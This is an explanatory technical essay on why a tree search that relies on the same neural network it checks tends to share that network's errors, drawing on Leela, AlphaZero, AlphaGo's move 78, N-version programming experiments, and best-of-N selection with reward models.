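# Correlated errors when a planner relies on the network it is meant to check

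## How a planner uses the network whose choices it checks

Many strong programs for chess and Go choose a move in two stages. A neural network processes the position once and gives every legal move a probability. A tree search then explores continuations several moves deep, and can check the network's choice by finding a different move from the one it rated highest. But the search relies on the network both to suggest which moves to explore and to evaluate the positions it reaches, so both can be wrong without any sign of a problem. Similarly, a language model can write several answers and a second trained model can pick the best one.

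In Leela Chess Zero, an open-source reconstruction of DeepMind's AlphaZero, search can correct the network's mistakes even though it relies on the same network. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe a position in which one side can force mate in two moves. Leela's network gives the right first move a probability of 5.8% and gives another move the highest probability. They collected 8,648 puzzles with the same fault and let the engine search each one using that network. With a limit of eight nodes (positions in the search), the engine played the right move in 53.7% of the puzzles, rising to 92.0% with 128 nodes and 99.1% with 2,048.

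An observer who does not know the solution to such a puzzle can still see that the network and the search rank different moves first, and can treat the difference as a warning. People already use this signal for other purposes. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) compares AlphaZero's probability for the best move before and after the search, and counts a large rise as a sign that a puzzle is counter-intuitive. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trains a chess network more often on positions where the search changed its probabilities a lot. False alarms seem rare, at least on puzzles. In 23,601 further cases where Leela's network already had the right move, an eight-node search kept it 99.98% of the time. However, all these puzzles have one clearly winning move, and the 8,648 failures include only puzzles where the network found the rest of the winning line once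 the first move had been played. The figures therefore show how well search corrects a particular kind of mistake and are not a general error rate.

The search never found the right move in 71 of the 8,648 puzzles, at any budget. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) gives a more famous example, Plaskett's puzzle, an endgame composition from the 1970s in which White can win only by starting with a knight check. Leela's network gave the check 7.4% and a capture 15.8%. After 60 million positions, 92.5% of the search had gone into the capture, although a third move, a pawn promotion, had a slightly higher average value than the others. Stockfish, which uses a different kind of search, found the forced mate. Someone comparing only the outputs of Leela's network and search would have seen the search concentrate on a move the network already rated above the right one, which would look like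 confirmation.

A shared error occurs when the network's first choice is wrong and the search that checks it accepts it. Identifying the possible sources of shared errors requires knowing what passes between the network and the search.

### The parts

A policy network takes a position and gives each possible action a probability. A program that acts on those probabilities directly, usually by taking the most probable action, follows the reactive policy. A value network takes a position and estimates how well it will turn out, commonly on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

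AlphaZero uses a single network both to suggest moves and to judge positions, as described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, already had this design because it made the program stronger. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compared separate networks with a combined one. The combined network predicted human professionals' moves slightly less well, but it judged positions better and added around 600 Elo points, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Sharing a network also makes the two outputs less independent of each other.

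A tree search starts from the current position and builds a tree in which each branch is a move leading to a new position. No program can build the whole tree. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts Go at roughly 10^170 legal positions, with about 250 moves to choose from at each turn. A search must therefore leave out nearly all positions, and AlphaZero leaves out more than most. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and relied on its network to choose them.

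The planner consists of the tree search and the networks it consults. A check is any second procedure whose result someone compares with a first choice to catch errors. A planner can serve as a check on the reactive policy, although its designers built it to win games.

### One simulation

The search runs as a series of simulations, also called visits. Each simulation goes from the root to a new position and back in four steps.

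The first step is selection. Starting at the root, the search follows at each position the move with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

where

- s is a position and a is a legal move in it;
- Q(s,a) is the average of all evaluations that earlier simulations brought back through that move, from the point of view of the player who is to move in s;
- P(s,a) is the prior, the policy network's probability for the move;
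- N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have gone through the move so far, and Σ N(s,b) is the total over all moves b in the position;
- c is a number that sets how much the second term counts. Braun uses 1.5; in Leela it grows slowly as visits accumulate.

The second term is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. The bonus for a move shrinks as the search tries it more often, so the search starts by following the network's initial ratings and then relies increasingly on the averages in Q.

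Eventually the path reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The second step, expansion, adds it, with a branch for each legal move. In the third step, evaluation, the network runs once on the new position. Its policy output becomes the priors of the new branches, and its value output becomes the result of the simulation. Silver and Schrittwieser's account of AlphaGo Zero treats expansion and evaluation as one step. The fourth step, backup, carries the value back to the root. Every move along the path gains one visit, and its Q becomes the new average. The sign of the value flips at each move on the way up, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

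When the simulations run out, the program plays the root move with the most visits. That is normally also the move with the highest Q, but the two can differ, as in Plaskett's puzzle.

### Four simulations by hand

Suppose a position has two legal moves, A and B. The policy network gives A a prior of 0.8 and B a prior of 0.2, so the reactive policy plays A. In this example, c is 1, and unvisited moves start with Q = 0, as in AlphaGo Zero. The total number of visits is zero before the first simulation, which would make the bonus zero for both moves, so the example follows Braun's version of the rule and counts the total as at least 1. All values are from the point of view of the player choosing between A and B.

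| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move followed | Value brought back | Q(A), Q(B) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.8 × 1/1 = 0.80 | 0 + 0.2 × 1/1 = 0.20 | A | +0.2 | +0.20, 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.60 | 0 + 0.2 × 1/1 = 0.20 | A | −0.6 | −0.20, 0 |
| 3 | −0.20 + 0.8 × 1.41/3 = 0.18 | 0 + 0.2 × 1.41/1 = 0.28 | B | +0.4 | −0.20, +0.40 |
| 4 | −0.20 + 0.8 × 1.73/3 = 0.26 | 0.40 + 0.2 × 1.73/2 = 0.57 | B | +0.3 | −0.20, +0.35 |

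The first simulation stops at the position right after A, which the network rates as slightly good. The second goes through A again and, since that position is now in the tree, continues to one of the opponent's replies. The reply is strong, and the network rates the resulting position at −0.6. This brings A's average below zero, so the third simulation tries B. After four simulations, each move has two visits. The fifth goes to B (0.48 against 0.33), giving it three visits to A's two. If the search stops there, the planner plays B instead of A, the move the policy preferred.

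The network enters this calculation in two places. The first is P, which provides guidance by determining what the check examines. If B's prior had been 0.02 instead of 0.2, the search would not have looked at B until the thirteenth simulation, even with the average for A stuck at −0.2. The second is the value at the end of each path, which goes into Q and provides the verdict by determining what the check accepts. Q also affects selection, so the verdict on one simulation becomes part of the guidance for the next. If the network had missed the strength of the opponent's reply and rated every position after A at +0.2, the search would not have looked at B before the seventh simulation.

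The rules of the game come from outside the network. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero uses them to work out the position that follows each sequence of moves, to determine whether a game is over, and to score it if it is. Leela also uses the rules, not the network, to score checkmates, stalemates and draws by rule exactly. A simulation that reaches the end of the game therefore returns an exact result, while any other returns the network's estimate. In the middle of a game, when the end is far off, most of Q comes from these estimates.

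### The training loop

The network also depends on the search, because it learned from it. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) describe this loop for the board game Hex and call it Expert Iteration. A tree search (the slow "expert") chooses moves, a network (the fast "apprentice") learns to imitate them, and the network then guides the next round of search. After training on the choices of an unguided search, the network won 87 of 162 games against that search. A search guided by the network beat the unguided one in 97% of games, whereas doubling the number of simulations without any network gave a win rate of only 56%.

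AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero run the loop on games that the program plays against itself, with 1,600 simulations per move in the first and 800 in the second. For each position the program records the share of visits that each move received, π(a), and once the game is over, its result z. Training then adjusts the network to make

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

small, along with a penalty on large weights. Here v is the network's value for the position and p(a) its probability for each move. The first term teaches the value output to predict results, and the second teaches the policy output to imitate the search. DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as becoming "its own teacher".

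One part of this lesson, the result z, comes from outside the network because the rules determine it. But these results come from games the planner chose to play, and the network learns nothing about kinds of positions that never come up in those games. This probably explains Leela's mistakes on the 8,648 puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training procedure on each puzzle to see what the network would have learned from it. The search visited the right move most often in 99.4% of the puzzles, so training on these positions would have corrected the network, which most likely never encountered them. In the other 49 puzzles, the network would have learned a wrong move from the search, usually because the value output rated the position after the winning move as lost.

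### Why the search is still stronger

Given how much the search borrows, one might expect it to add little. It adds a great deal. In the 2017 tests of AlphaGo Zero, the network alone, playing its top move, reached an Elo rating of 3,055. The same network with search, at five seconds a move, reached 5,185. Lan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search*, took the gap of about 2,000 points as a hint that better training of the policy could not easily replace search. Braun's much smaller chess network shows the same pattern with the search budget varied:

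| Searches per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| none (reactive policy) | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The weights are the same in every row. The first hundred simulations bring nearly 800 points, and the last tenfold increase brings 137.

A planner can correct the network's choices partly because it uses the network on thousands of positions, while the reactive policy uses it on only one. A network may misevaluate a sacrifice beforehand but evaluate it correctly two moves later, once the attack is under way. In 97.0% of Leela's failed puzzles, the value output rated the position after the right move above the position after the policy's top-ranked move. The network therefore had information that its policy output did not use, and looking one move ahead was enough to reveal it. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging over a large subtree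 also helps because the value output's errors tend to cancel. This holds when the errors scatter around the true values, but not when every position in the subtree shares the same error. Deeper searches also reach finished games more often, where the rules determine the score.

An Elo gap, however, is a poor measure of the mistakes that remain. A planner could gain 2,000 points by correcting the policy's ordinary oversights and still make nearly all of the same rarer, deeper mistakes, because ratings depend on wins and losses over whole games, not on which errors the two players share.

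### Best-of-N

Best-of-N selection is the simplest form of this arrangement. A language model acts as the policy and writes N answers to one question. A reward model, trained to score answers, rates each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. With N = 1, there is nothing to select, so the system follows the reactive policy. The language model provides the guidance by determining which answers are scored, and the reward model provides the verdict.

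Best-of-N sampling has no tree and no backup, which changes what the guidance can do. In a tree search, the bonus for a neglected move grows as the other moves collect visits, and a low average value pushes the search away from a move it had favoured. In best-of-N, each answer is sampled independently, so earlier answers do not improve later ones. If the policy writes a correct answer with probability p, at least one of N answers is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For N = 16, this is 56% when p = 5% but only 1.6% when p = 0.1%, and even a perfect reward model cannot select a correct answer that was never sampled. Sandmann and colleagues make a related point about language models that write out chains of reasoning, though they did not test it on such models. They argue that Leela's search can overcome a bad prior because it passes values back up the tree, while sampled chains have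 no such correction and reach a right answer only as often as the prior allows.

Plain best-of-N also has less of an outside check on its choices than chess search, where the rules score at least the finished games. The reward model does all the scoring, and developers often build it from the same base model as the policy.

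## What it means for two checkers to fail independently

Two systems fail independently when an error by one gives no information about whether the other is wrong on the same case. For a choice and the check that examines it, this means that

P(both wrong) = P(choice wrong) × P(check wrong).

If the choice is wrong in 10% of cases and an independent check is wrong in 1%, they are wrong together in 0.1%. Two quantities describe how a real pair behaves:

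- The lift is the actual value of P(both wrong) divided by the product on the right. A lift of 1 means independence. A lift of 5 means that joint errors are five times as common as they would be under independence, and a lift below 1 means that the two tend to go wrong on different cases.
- The miss rate is P(check wrong given choice wrong), the share of wrong choices on which the check is wrong too. Dividing it by the check's overall error rate gives the lift.

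### Errors that get past and errors that coincide

Suppose someone knows the right move in 10,000 positions and counts how often a policy and a planner find it. The numbers here are invented.

| | Planner right | Planner wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy right | 8,998 | 2 | 9,000 |
| Policy wrong | 952 | 48 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,950 | 50 | 10,000 |

The planner finds the right move in 952 of the 1,000 positions where the policy fails, so its miss rate is 4.8%. But 48 of its 50 errors are in positions the policy also got wrong. If the two failed independently, we would expect only five such positions (10% × 0.5% of 10,000), so the lift is 9.6.

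The number of errors that get past a check is not the same as how much its errors coincide with the policy's, though people often confuse the two. A cruder check that was wrong in 10% of positions, independently of the policy, would have a lift of 1, but it would miss 100 of the policy's errors, about twice as many as the planner, and reject 900 right moves where the planner rejects two. The lift matters most to someone who estimates the risk by multiplying error rates, because they would expect five joint errors and get 48.

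If a planner never replaced a right move with a wrong one, all its remaining errors would also be the policy's errors, and the lift would be at its maximum. A high lift is therefore not a defect in itself. The maximum is 1 divided by the policy's error rate, which is 10 in the table. The eight-node search that Sandmann and colleagues ran on Leela's puzzles came very close to this pattern, failing on about 4,000 puzzles that the network had got wrong and about five that the network had got right. Because the maximum rises as the policy's errors become rarer, lifts from different experiments are hard to compare.

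"Both wrong" includes cases where the planner and the policy choose different wrong moves. Comparing their moves would still flag these cases, so the miss rate is an upper limit on the share of errors that go unnoticed.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately and the system compares the outputs. The system can take a majority vote if it has three or more versions, or stop when the outputs differ if it has only two. In a Swedish railway system around Gothenburg, for example, signals turned red when two programs disagreed. People calculating the reliability of such systems usually assumed that the versions failed independently.

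In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

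The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives 127 as the number of shared-failure inputs expected under independence, so the lift for the whole group is about 10. The observed count was 100 standard deviations above the expected one.

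The counts for single pairs show that a program's own reliability is a poor guide to its value as a check. Version 8 failed on 323 inputs. Version 20 failed on 936, including all 323, so as a check on version 8 it has a miss rate of 100% and a lift of 1,068. Version 22 was the least reliable of the 27, with 9,656 failures, but only 36 were on inputs where version 8 also failed. Its miss rate is 11% and its lift 11.5, though it would raise far more false alarms than version 20.

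Some joint failures happened because programmers made the same mistake. To test whether three points lie on a line, a program can compute the angle at one of them and check whether it is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 times for this reason, and another failed 37 times, each time on an input where the first had also failed.

The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, one of the two people who had proposed N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph objected that the problem was small, the testing inadequate and the programming process informal. They pointed to their own later experiment at UCLA, in which programmers removed 82 faults from six versions before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the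 Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test independence. They found no sign that the UCLA group had run a statistical test. They also argued that the UCLA specification prescribed so much of the design that the versions could not differ much. By their account, a NASA-led group that included Kelly later collected the same kind of data on another set of programs and also rejected independence. In 2005 Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still called fault correlation a debatable topic.

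One of the objections is stronger for a check than for a voting system. Joseph argued that versions produce a wrong result only if they make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson replied that a voting system without a majority has failed anyway, which is true of a system that has to keep running. But a check only has to raise an alarm, and it does so when two wrong answers differ. The distinction probably made little difference in this experiment, because repeating the votes separately for each output gave the same results.

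Redundancy can still improve reliability when programs do not fail independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that groups of three of the 27 programs, deciding by majority vote, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups did worse than some single programs.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students and found similar results. Of the 48 programs that passed the acceptance test, 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Programs by different agents, in different languages, often failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the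 task called for the smallest circle containing them. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

### Why separate work is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why programs can fail together even if their authors share nothing but the specification. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that people might write for the task that would fail on input x. It measures how difficult x is. Two people working separately amount to two random draws from this population, so on a given input x both programs fail with probability θ(x)². At that level they are independent. But the input also varies, and averaging over inputs gives

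P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Here E[θ] is the average failure probability of one program, and its square is what independence predicts. The excess is the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative. Dividing by (E[θ])² gives the lift:

lift = 1 + Var(θ) / (E[θ])².

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together with probability 0.26, instead of the 0.25 expected if they were independent. Seeing one coin land tails makes the 0.6 condition more likely, and therefore makes the other coin more likely to land tails too.

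With programs the effect is usually much larger, because most inputs are easy for every program and failures concentrate on the rest. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five possible inputs. One of them comes up 99% of the time and no program fails on it, while on each of the other four between 10% and 70% of programs fail. A single program fails with probability 0.58%. Two programs fail together with probability 0.37%, but if their failures were independent the probability would be 0.0034%. The lift is 110, and the second program fails on 64% of the inputs on which the first fails.

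So a low failure rate does not show that failures are independent. Eckhardt and Lee prove that, on average over the programs people might write, failures are independent only if essentially every input is equally difficult, which they consider unlikely in most applications. For one plausible spread of difficulty, with an average failure probability of 2 in 10,000, they calculate that a majority vote needs 17 versions to bring the failure probability below one in a billion. If failures were independent, five would be enough. On an input where more than half of all programs fail, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

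### Methods with different weaknesses

In Eckhardt and Lee's model both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let them come from two, because teams can use different languages, tools or ways of testing. If method A has difficulty θA(x) and method B has difficulty θB(x), the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

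The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard under A also tend to be hard under B. If they tend to be easy under B, the covariance is negative and the lift falls below 1. In the coin example, suppose the second coin has a 0.6 chance of tails when the first has 0.4, and a 0.4 chance when the first has 0.6. The probability that both land tails is then 0.24, which is lower than it would be if the coins were independent.

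There is little evidence that this happens in practice. Littlewood and colleagues report that the correlation was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in an experiment they call rather contrived, in which errors were planted deliberately. They also warn that a method with very different weaknesses may produce programs so much less reliable that the pair ends up worse. This is the same trade-off between lift and miss rate.

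We have to measure how far two checkers' failures depend on each other rather than assume it. That requires ground truth and enough failures to count. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need. Game-playing programs fail often enough to make measurement possible, and chess endgames with few pieces provide the ground truth.

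### Three sources of coincidence

The errors of a policy and a planner can coincide for three reasons:

- **Hard cases.** Some positions are difficult for both systems, whatever they share.
- **Shared training.** Systems that learned from the same data, or that use the same weights, can have the same gaps.
- **Borrowed output.** One system takes the other's output as its input, errors included.

Eckhardt and Lee's model contains only hard cases, since their programs are independent once the input is fixed. The other two sources break that independence. Imagine training AlphaZero from scratch many times and testing every copy on one position. If the planner errs mainly in the copies whose policy errs, the two are linked by more than the position's difficulty. The full formula therefore has an extra term:

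P(both wrong) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB) + E[c(x)],

where A is now the policy, B is the planner, and c(x) is the covariance of their errors on the single position x. For separately written programs c(x) is zero. For a policy and its planner it is probably positive on most positions where either can fail.

A typical hard position has a long winning line that starts with a move that looks bad. The network finds few familiar patterns in it, and the search has to examine many moves. Designers can change which positions are hard by changing the method. For example, Stockfish solved Plaskett's puzzle, but Leela did not. Changing the method doesn't help with positions that are hard for every method they have.

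Designers can remove shared training as a reason for two checkers to fail together. A kind of position missing from AlphaZero's training games is new to both its policy output and its value output. A designer could train a separate value network on other games, though this would probably weaken the program's play. Any failures the two networks still shared would then count as hard cases. A study of programs written by language models suggests how much shared weights can matter. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that a majority vote among five programs achieved 44% of the reliability gain that independence would have allowed, but only 24% when all five came from the same model.

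To remove borrowed output, the search must give all moves equal priors and take its evaluations from somewhere else. This also weakens the search, as the Hex experiments of Anthony and colleagues showed. None of Knight and Leveson's programs read another program's output, so borrowed output did not contribute to their lift of about 10. A planner has this source of correlated error in addition to the other two.

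Best-of-N selection can also have all three: questions that are hard for any model, a base model shared by the policy and the reward model, and a reward model that sees only the policy's answers.

### Guidance and verdict

A check can use output from the network it is checking to guide its search or to reach its verdict. The difference shows in a position with two legal moves, where move B wins and move A leads only to a slight advantage, worth +0.3. The policy prefers A.

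Suppose first that every evaluation in the search is exact, but the policy gives B a prior of 0.001. With the selection rule and settings of the earlier worked example, the score of A never falls below 0.3, while the score of the unvisited B is 0.001 × √N after N simulations. The search does not try B until N reaches about 92,000. With any smaller budget it plays A, so its choice matches the policy's even though it never evaluated B. The error comes entirely from the policy's prior, because the search would have evaluated B correctly if it had tried it.

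Now suppose that both moves have a prior of 0.5, so the search tries B almost at once. But the network misjudges the sacrifice that B involves and rates the positions after it at −0.5. The search gives most of its visits to A and plays it. If the same misjudgment made the policy prefer A, even slightly, the search has examined the right move and still repeated the policy's mistake, because the network's evaluation of the positions after B was wrong.

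More simulations eventually overcome a low prior, but they correct a bad evaluation only if the search gets deep enough to reach the end of the game or positions that the network evaluates accurately. Replacing the priors and evaluations one at a time shows which caused the error. If the search finds B with exact evaluations and the old priors, the original evaluations were at fault.

In best-of-N, drawing more answers can likewise make up for poor guidance. The verdict fails when the N answers include a correct one but the reward model scores a wrong one higher, perhaps because it makes the same error as the policy. Drawing more answers may then make matters worse, since it adds wrong answers that the reward model could score above the correct one.

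## Good moves the search skips because the policy rates them low

A search can overrule the policy only in favour of a move it has tried. If it never tries the winning move, it repeats the policy's mistake no matter how accurate its evaluations are. The prior mostly determines how long the search goes without trying a move.

### How long an unlikely move waits

Suppose the policy gives one move a prior of 0.9, and all N simulations so far have gone through that move, with an average value of q. Another move has a small prior p and no visits. The search has no evaluation of it yet, so the program assigns it a starting value, here q − 0.1. With c = 1.5, the selection rule gives these scores:

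- favoured move: q + 1.5 × 0.9 × √N / (1 + N)
- unvisited move: q − 0.1 + 1.5 × p × √N

The search tries the unvisited move once its score is the higher of the two. The q cancels out, and √N / (1 + N) is almost exactly 1/√N when N is large, so the condition becomes

1.5 × p × √N > 0.1 + 1.35/√N.

Multiplying by √N turns this into a quadratic in √N, and the two sides are equal when

√N = (0.1 + √(0.01 + 8.1p)) / 3p.

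The middle column of the table gives the resulting N. The other two columns give N for starting values of q and q − 0.3.

| Prior of the unvisited move | No gap | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90 | 180 | 570 |
| 0.001 | 900 | 6,100 | 42,000 |
| 0.0001 | 9,000 | 460,000 | 4,000,000 |

Making a move's prior p ten times lower makes the wait ten times longer if there is no gap. If there is a gap, it can make the wait nearly a hundred times longer, because the wait for very unlikely moves then grows almost with the square of 1/p.

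The calculation assumes that q stays the same, that c is constant and that no other move takes visits. The result also depends heavily on the starting value of unvisited moves, which varies between programs. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of AlphaZero's rule in which values run from 0 to 1 and unvisited moves start at 0, the value of a loss. In an even position the gap is then 0.5, and a move with a prior of 0.01 is first visited after about 1,300 simulations instead of 180.

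The formula does not include the true value of an unvisited move, so the search takes just as long to try a winning move as a blunder with the same prior.

With the 800 simulations per move that AlphaZero used in training, and a gap of 0.1, the search never tries a move with a prior below about 0.0035. It has far more time in a match. At 80,000 positions a second, 460,000 simulations take about six seconds, so a long search will probably try every plausible move at the root. But the same rule applies at every position in the tree, and N counts only the visits to that position. Suppose a winning line needs two moves with priors of 0.001, separated by a forced reply, and the first looks 0.1 worse than the favoured move until the search finds the second. After N simulations from the root, the first move has only about 0.015 × √N visits. The search tries the second move only after the first has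 had 6,100 visits, which takes about 165 billion simulations from the root, or more than three weeks at AlphaZero's speed.

Training can make the search even less likely to try a move it has skipped. The policy learns to match the search's visit shares, so each training example in which a move has no visits pushes its prior down further. If the prior falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, the wait in the middle column becomes 75 times longer.

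A long search can fail even when it tries the right first move. In Plaskett's puzzle, Leela's policy gave the winning check a prior of 7.4%, so the search must have tried it within the first few dozen of its 60 million positions. Leela must have missed the solution because the search skipped moves further down the line or because it evaluated positions wrongly.

### Move 78

The most famous defeat of a program of this kind followed a move that the program rated as very unlikely. In March 2016 AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, played five games against Lee Sedol, a top Go player, and lost only the fourth. AlphaGo had separate policy and value networks, and its policy network had learned to imitate strong human players. *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), DeepMind's account of the match, reports that AlphaGo had a strong position for the first half of the game, then answered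 Lee's brilliant move 78 with a mistake and resigned after 180 moves. In IEEE Spectrum's *AlphaGo Wins Final Game In Match Against Champion Go Player*, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, says that the program had put the chance of a human playing move 78 at one in 10,000 and "had to start replanning at that point".

This estimate probably came from the policy network, whose output the search also used as its prior. If so, the search would have spent little or no time on move 78 before Lee played it. AlphaGo's settings differed from those in the calculation above, but the result, hundreds of thousands of visits to the position before the search tries the move, gives a rough idea of the scale.

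The low prior for move 78 cannot explain AlphaGo's wrong reply, because once Lee had played the move, the next search started from the resulting position. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, tweeted that the value network's output was about 70% at move 79 and only "dived" at move 87, according to NPR's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016). AlphaGo may also have neglected the right reply because of a low prior, but the figure for move 78 is not evidence of that. Aja Huang of DeepMind later suggested on a slide in a talk that the answer may have been too deep in the tree, or that the value network may have been weak because it had seen too few similar positions. According to notes on the talk in wineandgolover's forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a later version replied correctly, apparently after more training.

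In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *David Silver* episode, Silver later said that AlphaGo developed "delusions" in about one game in five, and that these gaps in its knowledge lasted for tens of moves. This also suggests that the problem was not a single skipped move, because the search no longer omits a reply once the opponent has played it.

The search can still choose a move with such a low probability. Google gives the same one-in-10,000 figure for move 37 of the second game, which AlphaGo played and which helped it win. Move 78, on the other hand, may not have been a good move. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond, a professional player, reviewed the game and became convinced that the move did not work. If so, AlphaGo's real failure was that it didn't find the refutation. Silver noted that it had plenty of time left but managed its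 clock by a simple rule. A program could instead search for longer whenever its opponent plays a move with a very low prior.

### Why a short search stays close to the policy

Even a search that has tried every move favours the policy's choice when the budget is small. Jean-Bastien Grill and colleagues at DeepMind showed why in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020). Write y(a) for the share of visits that move a receives. They proved that the selection rule approximately chooses the shares that maximize

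Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ Σ P(a) log(P(a) / y(a)), with λ = c √N / (k + N),

where k is the number of legal moves. The first sum is the average value of the chosen moves. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the shares depart from the prior. It is zero when the two are equal and grows without limit as the share of any move with a positive prior approaches zero. So the search looks for valuable moves but pays a penalty for leaving the policy, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The exact solution is

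y(a) = λ P(a) / (α − Q(a)),

where α is the number that makes the shares add up to 1.

The proof shows that, if we treat visit counts as continuous, the move with the highest score in the selection rule is also the one whose next visit increases the objective fastest. The search therefore moves towards the solution one visit at a time. If the solution stayed fixed, then with k legal moves and N simulations, no move's visit share would end up more than (k − 1) / (k + N) away from it (Grill and colleagues count one extra visit for each move). With 30 legal moves, this bound is 3.5 percentage points after 800 simulations, but after eight it is 76 points, which is too loose to be much use.

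For large N, λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so a hundred times as many simulations make the penalty about ten times weaker. Suppose the policy gives move A a prior of 0.99 and move B a prior of 0.01, but B is better by 0.5, and the search already knows both values exactly. With c = 1.5, the optimal share for B is:

| Simulations | Share of visits for B |
|---|---|
| 8 | 19% |
| 100 | 71% |
| 800 | 90% |

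The objective still favours A after eight simulations, even though the evaluations are correct. Agreement between the policy and such a short search comes partly from the selection rule, so it is weak evidence that the policy is right. In a real search B is at an even greater disadvantage, because its value is unknown until the first visit.

Grill and colleagues argue that visit counts cause other problems when the search budget is small. A newly discovered good move needs many more visits before the counts reflect it, and a few visits can only roughly represent how strongly each move should be preferred. They replaced the counts with the exact solution that they approximate, and used it for acting, searching and training. Their version was much less sensitive to the budget and beat AlphaZero on Atari games and continuous control tasks. It reacts faster to what the search has found, but still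 relies on a starting value for moves the search hasn't visited.

### What the remedies cost

Designers have several ways to make a search try unlikely moves sooner. The example used here to compare them is a position with 30 legal moves. The policy gives a probability of 0.9 to a favourite and 0.0001 to the winning move, and splits the rest equally among the other 28. As before, c is 1.5, and every other move looks 0.1 worse than the favourite.

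| Remedy | When the search first tries the winning move | Simulations spent on other moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | After about 460,000 simulations | About 1,000 on the 28 others |
| Noise with a quarter of the weight, spread evenly | After about 210 | 28 on the 28 others |
| One forced visit for each move | Within the first 30 | 29, in every position where the rule applies |
| Square roots of the priors, rescaled to add up to 1 | After about 530 | About 140 on the 28 others |
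| Sampling 16 moves by the priors | At once, but in only about 2% of searches | At least 3 on each of the 15 other sampled moves |

During training, AlphaZero mixes random noise into the priors at the root. AlphaGo Zero gave the noise a quarter of the weight. The noise is very uneven, so each search gives a large boost to a few moves and almost none to the rest. It adds no simulations but diverts some to bad moves. Over many training games, the noise helps the policy learn neglected moves, but it doesn't help a later search that checks the policy without noise. It also doesn't affect the priors for the opponent's replies, because it applies only at the root. Danihelka and colleagues point out that noise can worsen a policy that was already optimal.

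Forcing the search to visit every move at the root once ensures that it skips none of them. One visit is often enough to reveal the policy's mistake, as it was in nearly all the puzzles that Leela's policy failed. The number of simulations this takes depends on the game. Go on a full-size board has up to 362 possible actions, so visiting each once would use almost half of an 800-simulation search. Forcing every reply as well would take about 131,000 more simulations, so forced visits are practical only near the root.

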